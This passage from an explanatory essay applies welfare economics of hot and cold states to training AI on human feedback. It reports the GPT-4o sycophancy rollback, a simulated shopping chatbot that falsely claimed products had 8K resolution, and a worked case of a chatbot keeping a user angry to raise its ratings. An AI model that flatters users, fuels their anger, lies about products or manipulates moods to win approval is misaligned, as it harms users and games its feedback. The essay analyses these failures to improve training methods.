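Both of her forecasts are wrong in both rows, but a wrong forecast leads to a wrong choice only if it has the wrong sign. She should stay out if the cost is below 3 a day. When calm, she would stay out only if the cost were below about 1.7, and when excited, she would stay out if it were below 6. So her calm choice is wrong for costs between about 1.7 and 3, and her excited choice is wrong for costs between 3 and 6.

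The excited woman chooses wrongly over a wider range of costs in this example, but that depends on the numbers. If she minded the tiredness four-fifths as much when excited as when calm, her excited choice would be wrong only for costs between 3 and about 3.3. So the standard gives no general reason to trust either state.

These utility numbers are hard to measure. The woman's choices at midnight show how she ranks her options while excited, but not how a unit of utility in that state compares with a unit when she is calm. If an excited unit were worth only half a calm one, the night would be worth 4.5 instead of 9, and the total, after a loss of 2 a day, would be −1.5 instead of +3. When she plans in the afternoon, she does weigh excitement against tiredness, but projection bias distorts her plans. Researchers who estimate α from choices therefore have to make assumptions about how utility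 compares across states.

The standard also depends on the ethical assumption that a person's welfare is the sum of what she gets in each state. Suppose the woman forecasts everything correctly and, when calm, still doesn't want to be someone who dances until dawn. By this standard she is wrong to go home when the total is +3, unless we subtract something for her disapproval. We would then have to decide how much to subtract, and she may disapprove only when she is calm.

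### Choices that do not conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a working paper that they published as an article the following year, tried to avoid measuring utility at all. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect what a person chooses but that an adviser would not treat as relevant to her welfare. Examples are the time at which she chooses and which option is the default. *C*(*X*, *d*) stands for the options in *X* that she is willing to choose under condition *d*. Option *x* is then better than option *y*, written *x P\* y*, if

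*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every admitted situation (*X*, *d*) in which *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

*x* is better than *y* if she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*. A single such choice of *y*, under any admitted condition, rules out this ranking. She doesn't have to choose *x* every time, since she might sometimes prefer a third option to both.

The criterion never overrules an admitted choice, because an option she chooses can't rank below another she could have had. Bernheim and Rangel proved that every other criterion with this property ranks the same pairs of options or fewer. They also proved that the rankings can't be circular. Suppose she never chose fruit when she could have cake, never chose crisps when she could have fruit, and never chose cake when she could have crisps. Then she couldn't choose any of the three when offered them all, but the theory assumes that she always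 chooses something.

Applying the criterion to hot and cold states requires separating the state in which a person chooses from the state in which she experiences the result. The two economists treat hunger at the time of eating as part of the option, so a sandwich eaten when hungry and the same sandwich eaten when full are different options. But hunger can also affect someone who is ordering food for another day. Their test is to imagine that an adviser chooses for her. If he orders her lunch for Thursday, she will be just as hungry on Thursday, so her hunger then is part of the option. Her hunger at the time of ordering is an ancillary condition, because it no longer matters when someone else places the order.

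Similarly, staying out until dawn is the same option whether the woman decides at midnight or in the afternoon. If the tiredness reduces her utility by 2 each day, she chooses to go home when calm and to stay when excited, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other. The result is the same if the reduction is 4, even though total true utility changes from +3 to −3. The criterion ranks the options only when she would make the same choice in both states. She would always stay if the reduction were 1, and always go home if it were 7.

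Bernheim and Rangel accept this limitation. Some people would trust the choice she makes in advance, because temptation can't interfere with it, while others would trust the one she makes in the moment, because only then does she appreciate the reward. Choices alone can't settle this disagreement. Asking her which choice should count doesn't help either, because she has to answer at some particular time, and if she answers in advance, she is judging from one of the two positions in dispute. Asking her when she ought to answer raises the same problem.

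Another possibility is to give more weight to the state in which she spends more time. Bernheim and Rangel (2005) showed that if hot episodes are very short, weighting each state's preferences by how often they prevail leaves the calm preferences as the standard, even if what people do in hot episodes has lasting effects.

Weighting states by time, like counting selves, ignores how much is at stake in each state. Suppose the woman is excited for 1 percent of her life, and we apply these weights to her forecasts in the case where tiredness lowers her welfare by 2 a day. The result is 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.93, so she should go home, although every such night is really worth 3 to her. The two economists later raised other doubts about following a person's usual choice, since there is no obvious way to count conditions and a person may decide best in an unusual one.

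### When a choice counts as a mistake

The choice-based criterion can rank more options if we admit fewer choices as evidence. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing between. She may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact, forecast the consequences wrongly or been slow to learn from experience. They call such a choice a mistake if it conflicts with the choices she makes when she understands her options.

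Evidence of the misunderstanding has to come from something other than the choice itself. In one of their examples, a man chooses one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we should follow the choice he made when he heard both described. A test of what he knew could also provide evidence. Where there is no hard evidence, they would let an economist treat a choice as provisionally suspect and leave it out, then report how the conclusions change when it is included.

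On this definition, strong feeling alone is not a reason to discard a choice. Bernheim and Rangel discard choices that addicts make when exposed to drug cues because they believe the cues disrupt forecasting in the brain. Someone who is excited but understands her options has not made a mistake in their sense.

The woman in the example misunderstands her options in both states. In the afternoon she undervalues the night by 4, and at midnight she underestimates each day's tiredness by half. If we discard both choices, we have nothing left to rank the options with, but if we discard only one, we need a reason why one forecasting error disqualifies a choice and the other doesn't.

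For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with severe dementia, the economists suggest using the choices of similar people who can decide properly. In the woman's case, it would be better to correct her forecasts and ask her again. She could keep a diary of how she felt during several late nights and the days after, and read it before deciding. If she then made the same choice in the afternoon and at midnight, we could rank the options by her choices. If her choices still differed, a misunderstanding would no longer plausibly explain it, and the options would remain unranked.

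### Adding up feelings

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed measuring welfare by what people feel instead of what they choose. He distinguished decision utility, the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. To measure experienced utility, researchers would record how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment and add up these measurements over time, so that both intensity and duration count.

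If the numbers in the example are totals of feeling, experienced utility gives the same answers as true utility, +3 and −3. The answers can differ when people want something more than they enjoy it. Suppose the 9 is what the excited woman would give up to stay, but her enjoyment is only 4. After subtracting 2 a day, her feelings add up to 4 − 6 = −2, so she should go home. An economist who inferred her utility from her choice at midnight would get this wrong. The same could happen with an addict who craves a drug much more than they enjoy it.

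Comparing intensity with duration is difficult. Suppose the woman rates her excitement at 9 for one hour, and her tiredness at −2 for one hour on each of the next three days. The total is 9 − 6 = 3. If the tiredness lasts for two hours a day, the total is 9 − 12 = −3. This arithmetic is valid only if a feeling rated 8 is exactly twice as strong as one rated 4, and ordinary ratings don't guarantee that. To set the scale properly, someone has to judge how many minutes of mild pain are as bad as one minute of severe pain. Captain Ahab would probably give a much higher figure with the iron on his leg than a month later. So the scale itself can depend on whether the person judging is in a hot or cold state.

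People don't weigh pain as the criterion requires, even in retrospect. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and his colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. About two-thirds of them chose to repeat the longer trial. They chose wrongly, judged by the total of their feelings, because the longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They apparently gave too much weight to how the trial ended and too little to how long it lasted.

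Another weakness of ratings of life as a whole is that they depend on whatever a person is attending to when she answers, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) pointed out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Reports of momentary feelings avoid some of this problem because they don't require her to weigh up the different parts of her life.

People may use a rating scale differently when their circumstances change, as the dialysis patients may have done. Even momentary ratings can therefore be hard to compare, such as an excited woman's 9 and a tired woman's −2.

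Feelings are also probably not all that matters. A dying woman may refuse a strong painkiller because she wants a clear head when she says goodbye to her children. She may suffer more as a result, and the goodbye may not feel good enough to make up for it. If only feelings count, she has then made a mistake, even though she knew exactly what she was choosing. Kahneman himself regarded such totals as only one part of well-being. In later work, Bernheim granted that treating welfare as well-being is intuitively appealing, but argued that attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties.

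### The inner rational agent

Many economists who find that choices vary with context try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors, which may come from limited attention, information, reasoning ability or self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. The economists then use the purified preferences to measure the person's welfare.

Infante and colleagues objected that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use it explain the faults in detail but say almost nothing about how the inner agent reasons, or why that reasoning should produce consistent preferences. Psychologists have no evidence that such an agent exists. Conscious reasoning may have evolved to support older, automatic processes, in which case we shouldn't expect it to make every decision on its own.

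The three economists illustrate the objection with Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine someone with Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. If the reasons for cake and for fruit don't settle which is better, this improved Joe can take whichever catches his eye without making a reasoning error, so his choice may still depend on where the cake is. Removing Joe's errors would then not reveal a single preference that he had all along.

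Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify Joe's preference without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then the cake is a mistake by his own standards. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, he weighs these things and buys the cake. Later, when he is no longer hungry, he sees his waistline in a mirror and regrets eating it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted, in the cafeteria, having to eat fruit.

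Joe's regret in front of the mirror can't show that his cafeteria judgement was wrong, because he would regret acting on either judgement while holding the other. Infante and colleagues argue that if we ask him which situation best represents his true self, his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

This objection is strongest when the dispute is about how to weigh things that a person values in both states, and weaker when she has made an error that we can check independently. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have made a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price regardless of anyone's opinion of them. A false forecast is a similar error, because the woman can compare the tiredness she expected with the tiredness she later feels. We can correct that forecast without assuming an inner agent, but doing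 so doesn't tell us how much tiredness a night's excitement is worth.

Bernheim and Rangel can also answer much of the objection. When the choices that remain after they discard mistakes still conflict, they leave the options unranked instead of assuming that one ranking must be correct. Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion unhelpful for this reason, and regard discarding suspect choices as a form of purification. But Bernheim and Rangel need only show that someone misunderstood her options, without assuming that she would have had consistent preferences if she had understood them.

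Another defence distinguishes between how people reason and whether their preferences fit together. *The Econ within or the Econ above* calls these procedural and structural rationality, and argues that an account based on structural rationality makes sense of purification without an inner agent. This may answer the psychological part of the objection, but it does not solve Joe's problem, because always choosing cake would be as consistent as always choosing fruit.

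Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version of the method. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old questionnaire. She can adjust them until they are consistent enough to guide a decision, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

### Opportunities

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, had already proposed an "opportunity criterion" in 2004 that does not require consistent preferences. Under this criterion, a person is better off when she has more options, whatever she chooses and even if her choice varies with her state. He thinks economists should advise citizens rather than an imaginary planner who looks after them. Infante and colleagues argue that citizens who know their choices depend on context may still want officials to respect those choices.

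If the city makes all its nightclubs close at midnight, the woman is worse off on the opportunity criterion because she can no longer stay out. We don't need to know her α, her feelings, which of her choices was a mistake, or whether her loss from tiredness would have been 2 or 4 a day.

Bernheim and Rangel objected to Sugden's criterion on the grounds that people care about what they end up with as well as what they could have had. They also thought that it ignores useful evidence, because choices are not completely inconsistent. No way of presenting the options would make a typical person choose two years in prison over two weeks at a resort in Hawaii, but the criterion does not use this fact.

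Self-restraint raises a further difficulty. Suppose the woman can pay a friend in the afternoon to take her home at eleven, however much she protests. Allowing this arrangement gives her one more option in the afternoon but, if she uses it, one fewer at midnight. Counting options doesn't settle whether her freedom in the afternoon or at midnight matters more. And if resisting temptation takes effort, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an extra option can make her worse off even when she turns it down.

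Sugden's approach makes more sense as a guide to what governments and markets should offer than as advice to the woman herself. In the review *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Collins describes Sugden's later book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. A contractarian judges a set of rules by whether each person could agree to it, not by how much welfare it produces. The woman might well agree to let nightclubs stay open even if she wished she had gone home.

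### Where the criteria disagree

The table shows what each criterion implies about the night out, if the woman's feelings match the numbers in the example, and what an economist would have to know to apply each one.

| Criterion | Tiredness costs 2 a day | Tiredness costs 4 a day | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | Stay out | Go home | The value of each consequence in the state in which she experiences it, on one scale |
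| Unambiguous choice | No ranking | No ranking | What she chooses in each state, and evidence of any misunderstanding |
| Experienced utility | Stay out | Go home | The intensity and duration of her feelings |
| Opportunity | Keep both options open | Keep both options open | Which options she has, and when |

Better measurement would resolve some of these disagreements. If the woman used a diary to correct her forecasts and then made the same choice in both states, the choice-based criterion would rank her options, probably in the same order as true utility. Records of how she felt could also show whether her desire to stay out was stronger than her enjoyment of it.

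Other disagreements are about what welfare is, and a diary could not settle them. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches that require a person's welfare ranking to be the same in every context from those that treat the consumer as sovereign. An economist who requires a single ranking must either choose between the woman's afternoon and midnight judgements or combine them. One who treats her as sovereign can accept that she goes home one night and stays out the next, without calling either choice a mistake.

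The choice of criterion also depends on who has to act. Suppose a friend sees her at midnight and knows from past occasions that she will be miserable for three days. He can reasonably use that knowledge to persuade her to leave. A city council setting closing times knows almost nothing about her, and its rule will apply to thousands of people who are affected differently by a late night. It has a stronger reason to leave the choice open, even if it accepts that some of them will stay too long.

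## AI systems that learn from feedback given in different states

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. People make these judgements when they are calm, but also when they are tired, upset or excited, so developers have to decide which state's preferences to follow.

Suppose a man who has just quarrelled with his brother asks a chatbot at midnight to write a message breaking off contact. The chatbot could take his side and write a harsh message, or it could suggest that he wait until morning. At midnight he prefers the answer with the harsh message, but by breakfast he prefers the one that suggested waiting.

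### How comparisons train an AI system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the AI system itself. If *r*(*x*,*y*) is the score of answer *y* to request *x*, the reward model predicts that people will prefer *y* to a rival answer *y*′ with probability

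*σ*(*r*(*x*,*y*) − *r*(*x*,*y*′)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each half the time. An answer that leads by 1 should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 should win 88 percent.

The usual method assumes that one stable preference underlies the choices. It treats the probability that people prefer one answer to another as fixed, and disagreements as noise that cancels out over enough comparisons. The man's change of mind between midnight and breakfast is not noise of this kind, because he would probably make the same change after the next quarrel.

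Many comparisons come from paid raters, who judge answers to other people's requests. A rater who reads the man's request is not angry with his brother, but she may be tired, or upset by something she has just read. A good answer has to take his anger into account, but her tiredness has nothing to do with what would help him. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, her tiredness is an ancillary condition. The reward model can use any signs of anger in his request, but the request contains no information about the rater.

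Users also rate answers to their own requests, often by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The man knows far more about the quarrel than a paid rater does, but he rates the answer while still angry and before he knows how his brother will react.

Developers can also treat behaviour as a sign of preference, for example by recording whether the man copies the message or how long he keeps chatting. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argued in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that behaviour results from people's values and irrationalities together, so an algorithm can't separate the two without further assumptions. If the man sends the message, he may have wanted to break with his brother or he may have lost his temper, and his behaviour is the same in both cases.

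Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for each user every day. Some features of a video, such as its storyline, matched the user's preferences, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploited irrationalities. A system that knew everything about the users and aimed to get them to finish videos succeeded about 77 percent of the time. On a scale where doing something else scored 0, its users scored about −2.4. When a system chose the videos that users would most enjoy, they finished only 46 percent but scored about +3. The simulation assumes that cliffhangers have no value to anyone. With real people, we would first have to decide whether something they want only in a hot state counts as a value or an irrationality.

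### Training on a mixture of states

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, replaced the single stable preference with one that depends on the rater's state. They write *r*(*x*,*y*|*s*) for how highly a rater in state *s* values an answer. The probability that she prefers *y* to *y*′ is then

*pₛ* = *σ*(*r*(*x*,*y*|*s*) − *r*(*x*,*y*′|*s*)).

This looks like the state-dependent utility *u*(*c*,*s*), but here *s* is the state of the person judging the answer, who may not be the person receiving it. Training data combine judgements people made in many states, usually without recording which ones, so the reward model fits the average of *pₛ* over those states.

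Random variation in raters' moods mostly cancels out in this average, but a shift in the same direction among many raters does not, for example when they all work long hours on disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under this strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional support.

Suppose that raters who are not under strain split evenly between the two answers to the man's request, while 65 percent of raters under strain prefer the one that takes his side. If a fifth of the judgements come from raters under strain, the average preference for that answer is

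0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53.

To fit this average, the reward model has to give the answer a lead of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

The next stage of training can greatly amplify this small lead. Developers usually penalise the AI system for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has strength *λ* and training works perfectly, a change of Δ*r* in the lead multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δ*r*/*λ*). With a *λ* of 0.1, that factor is about 3.3, so a system that would have given the two answers equally often takes the man's side 77 percent of the time. With a *λ* of 1, the factor is only 1.13, and the share is 53 percent.

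These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no direct evidence that a shift in rater state has affected any deployed system. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers review violent or abusive material, and much less from comparing answers. Real training may also fall short of the formula's ideal, and later stages of training may weaken the effect.

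Hiring more raters would not remove a shared bias. If 1,000 people work in teams of 200, and the correlation between teammates' judgements is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation leaves the average shift at 3 percentage points but makes it harder to measure. Developers could miss the bias when they test the reward model, because the model will seem accurate if the test judgements come from raters under the same strain.

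Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge answers, but this does not necessarily remove the bias that tired raters introduce. An AI judge that learned from strained raters could pass their preferences on to the next system.

### How consistent are people's judgements?

Direct tests of how mood, fatigue or arousal affects people's ratings of AI answers seem to be rare, if any exist. The closest evidence on fatigue comes from people who label texts for other purposes. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled texts as expressing positive or negative feeling. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at first and between 1.7 and 1.9 times by the sixth and seventh batches, though the increase was clear for only two of them. Agreement among the three also fell most steeply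 in the later batches. This looks like fatigue, but a change in the texts could produce a similar pattern.

What people have just read may also influence their ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed a tendency to rate a text as less subjective after reading several highly subjective ones. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that assigns labelling work according to annotators' mood and fatigue. But its tests used simulated annotators and assumed that mood and fatigue mattered, so the results can't show whether they do.

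People who rate AI answers are often inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which the same person had judged identical or very similar items. In one of them, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer to the same request differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 57 percent of these cases as ratings with no real preference behind them, and another 32 percent as preferences formed on the spot.

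In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One person gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0. The less consistent half of the raters also gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13 points as the shift in the average from removing inconsistent raters. But if the two halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half that. Part of the link between consistency and severity may also be automatic, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

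Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure anyone's mood or tiredness. They argued that carelessness can't explain all the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained very little of it, so passing states could be a cause, but so could chance or differences in wording. A preference that depends on a person's state is different from having no preference. The man might choose the harsh message after every quarrel and reject it every morning, which would look inconsistent only to someone who didn't know when he had been angry.

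An experiment could test the effect of rater state directly by having raters compare the same pairs of answers when rested and after two hours of distressing material, with the order of the two conditions randomised. Researchers would need about 170 independent judgements in each condition to detect a change in preference from 50 to 65 percent, and more than 4,000 to detect a change from 50 to 53 percent. Deliberately distressing people raises ethical problems, but developers could begin by checking their existing records to see whether raters' choices drift over a work shift or after a run of upsetting requests.

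### Do people know when they want help?

People may also be wrong about what drives their preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 office workers 15 pairs each of imaginary situations in which they had to write an email, and asked which email they would rather have an AI system help with. The situations varied in urgency, writing effort, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine.

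Afterwards the participants ranked urgency as the most important influence on their choices, slightly ahead of effort. But effort had the most influence on their actual choices, and urgency had almost no overall effect. A simple rule that weighted the four features based on what people said predicted 57.7 percent of the choices, one that weighted them based on what people chose predicted 61.3 percent, and one that weighted them equally predicted 58.9 percent.

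These differences are small, and the researchers probably tested the second rule on the same choices they had used to set its weights, which would have given it an advantage. The choices were also hypothetical. Someone reading about an urgent email is not under pressure herself, and may underestimate how much she would want help if she were. The participants' belief that urgency matters could therefore be more accurate than their choices suggest. To find out, researchers would have to offer people help with real emails, some close to a deadline.

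### What users approve of at the time

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Such answers would suit a user in a hot state better than the same user after calming down.

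OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward signal when it trained the GPT‑4o update. According to its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

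OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not report how users felt when they rated answers, so we can't tell from the episode whether their feelings affected the ratings. But it does show that users' immediate approval can be a poor guide to whether a system serves them well.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or values, or leading her to act against them. The risk was severe in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

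Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the chatbot had written for them. One said, "it wasn't me." These cases resemble the man's quarrel, but the study can't show how common such regret is. Most users never return to report how things turned out, and those who click a rating button may differ from those who don't.

People may like agreeable answers for reasons other than misjudging their usefulness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. *User Detection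 and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10 percent of the user discussions it examined were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, sometimes because it had supported people through difficult times. Someone in distress may want comfort more than advice, and a developer who judges the chatbot only by its advice would overlook this.

### Four ways to handle changing preferences

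A developer could deal with preferences that change with a person's state in at least four ways. The table shows what each would mean for the man who quarrelled with his brother.

| Option | What the chatbot does at midnight | Whose judgement has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the present state | Writes the harsh message | The man's when he makes the request |
| Average over states | Gives the answer that wins most comparisons overall | Each state's, according to how many ratings people give in it |
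| Ask again later | Gives the kind of answer that people still approve of afterwards | The later state's |
| Let users set rules while calm | Follows an instruction he wrote on an ordinary day | The calm state's |

**Serving the present state** is the least paternalistic option, because the chatbot does what the man asks, and this requires little personal information. But a developer who also wants to serve the man's mood has to detect or record it, and this may not improve the answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that a language model became more sycophantic when it received information that a user had recently been lonely, distressed, optimistic or content.

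The usual method already **averages over states**, though developers rarely choose this deliberately. It can be unfair to one state because comparisons don't fully reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose the harsh message leads by 3 when the man is angry and trails by 1 when he is calm, and he gives 30 percent of his ratings while angry. The average lead is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 in favour of the harsh message. But he chooses it in 95 percent of his angry comparisons and 27 percent of his calm ones, or about 47 percent overall, so the reward model favours waiting.

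If he gave 40 percent of his ratings while angry, the share would rise to 54 percent and the reward model would score the harsh message higher, even though his preferences in each state had not changed. To correct for the effect of when people choose to give ratings, developers would have to know what state each person was in, which would mean monitoring users' moods.

The case for correction is simpler with paid raters, because their strain is irrelevant to what users need. Developers can reduce that strain by providing breaks, support and limits on disturbing material, without monitoring anyone's mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that good working conditions may improve the data as well as protect the workers.

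**Asking again later** gives people time to see the consequences of an answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with a shopping chatbot, using another AI model to play the customers. Training on ratings given immediately after the conversation raised the customers' satisfaction, but the value of their purchases fell until it was negative. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. When the customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot, training raised both their satisfaction and the value of what they bought. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

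The simulated customers had fixed requirements, so the later ratings corrected false beliefs, not the effects of a temporary change in what they wanted. The man's rating may change overnight for either reason. He may have learned that the message hurt his brother more than he intended, or he may have stopped being angry. A developer who uses only the morning rating gives priority to the later state in both cases. Like Captain Ahab's thanks, that rating comes from someone who no longer feels what made the other choice attractive.

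Asking later also gives the man less privacy, because the company has to keep a record of the quarrel and contact him about it. Simulating the outcome avoids the follow-up, but then someone has to decide how the simulated man feels in the morning.

**Letting users set rules while calm** resembles a self-binding directive. ChatGPT already lets people write custom instructions, and the man might ask it to hold any angry message to his family until eight the next morning. Applying the rule to every family message he wrote after 11 p.m. would protect his privacy, because the chatbot wouldn't have to judge whether he was angry, but it would also delay harmless messages.

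The rule gives him little protection if he can cancel it immediately. If he can't, the company is enforcing his earlier wishes against his present ones, and needs an exception for emergencies. A compromise would be to require a few hours' notice to cancel, as with Schelling's imaginary device for smokers.

Lai and colleagues doubt that settings pages work well, because people misidentify what drives their preferences. They recommend learning from users' behaviour instead and showing users what it reveals. Behaviour includes what people do in hot states, so learning from it can't replace deciding which state should govern, but it could help people write better rules. If the chatbot showed the man that he had regretted four of his last five midnight messages, he could better predict whether he would regret the next one when deciding what to do about it.

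### When the system can change the state

All four options become harder to apply if the AI system can influence the user's state. Suppose the man rates the best available answer at 6 out of 10 when he is calm and 9 when he is angry, because anger makes him enjoy agreement more. If he is angry during half of his conversations, his average rating is 7.5. If the chatbot's answers keep him angry during 80 percent of his conversations, the average rises to 8.4. Training for high ratings could therefore favour answers that make him angry, even though they don't help him more and nobody intended this.

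Serving the present state gives no protection, because the system helped create that state. Averaging across states doesn't help either, because the system can change how often each one occurs. The developer could ask again in the morning, but the chatbot may have kept the quarrel going overnight. Even if the man writes his rules on a calm afternoon, weeks of conversation with the chatbot may already have influenced what he thinks of his brother.

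Liang and colleagues deal with part of this problem. In their method, the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by making customers too optimistic about a purchase. But this only removes the incentive to distort people's forecasts. If the chatbot changes what people want, they may be satisfied with an outcome they would previously have rejected.

Knowledge of how a person's preferences change can be used to help her or to exploit her. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, developed a method for estimating each shopper's projection bias from past purchases, partly to help sellers design bundles of products. Someone could use the same estimate to warn a shopper that she tends to buy too much when she is enthusiastic, or to tell a seller when to offer her the larger bundle. Gorman and Armstrong concluded that it is more dangerous for an AI system to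 know people's irrationalities than their values, because it can exploit the irrationalities without giving people anything of value in return.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and instead govern how AI systems influence them over time. They want people's preferences to develop without manipulation and in ways people endorse on reflection. Their proposal addresses the problem of influence directly, but because it favours reflective judgement, it depends on whether the calm state should have authority.

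A developer could instead judge a system by preferences users recorded before they began using it. The system could not have influenced those preferences, so making people angry would not improve its evaluation. But this standard would also count against some changes for the better. If the man recorded his wish to break with his brother, and a conversation then helped him see that he had misunderstood the quarrel, his earlier preference would be the wrong one to serve.
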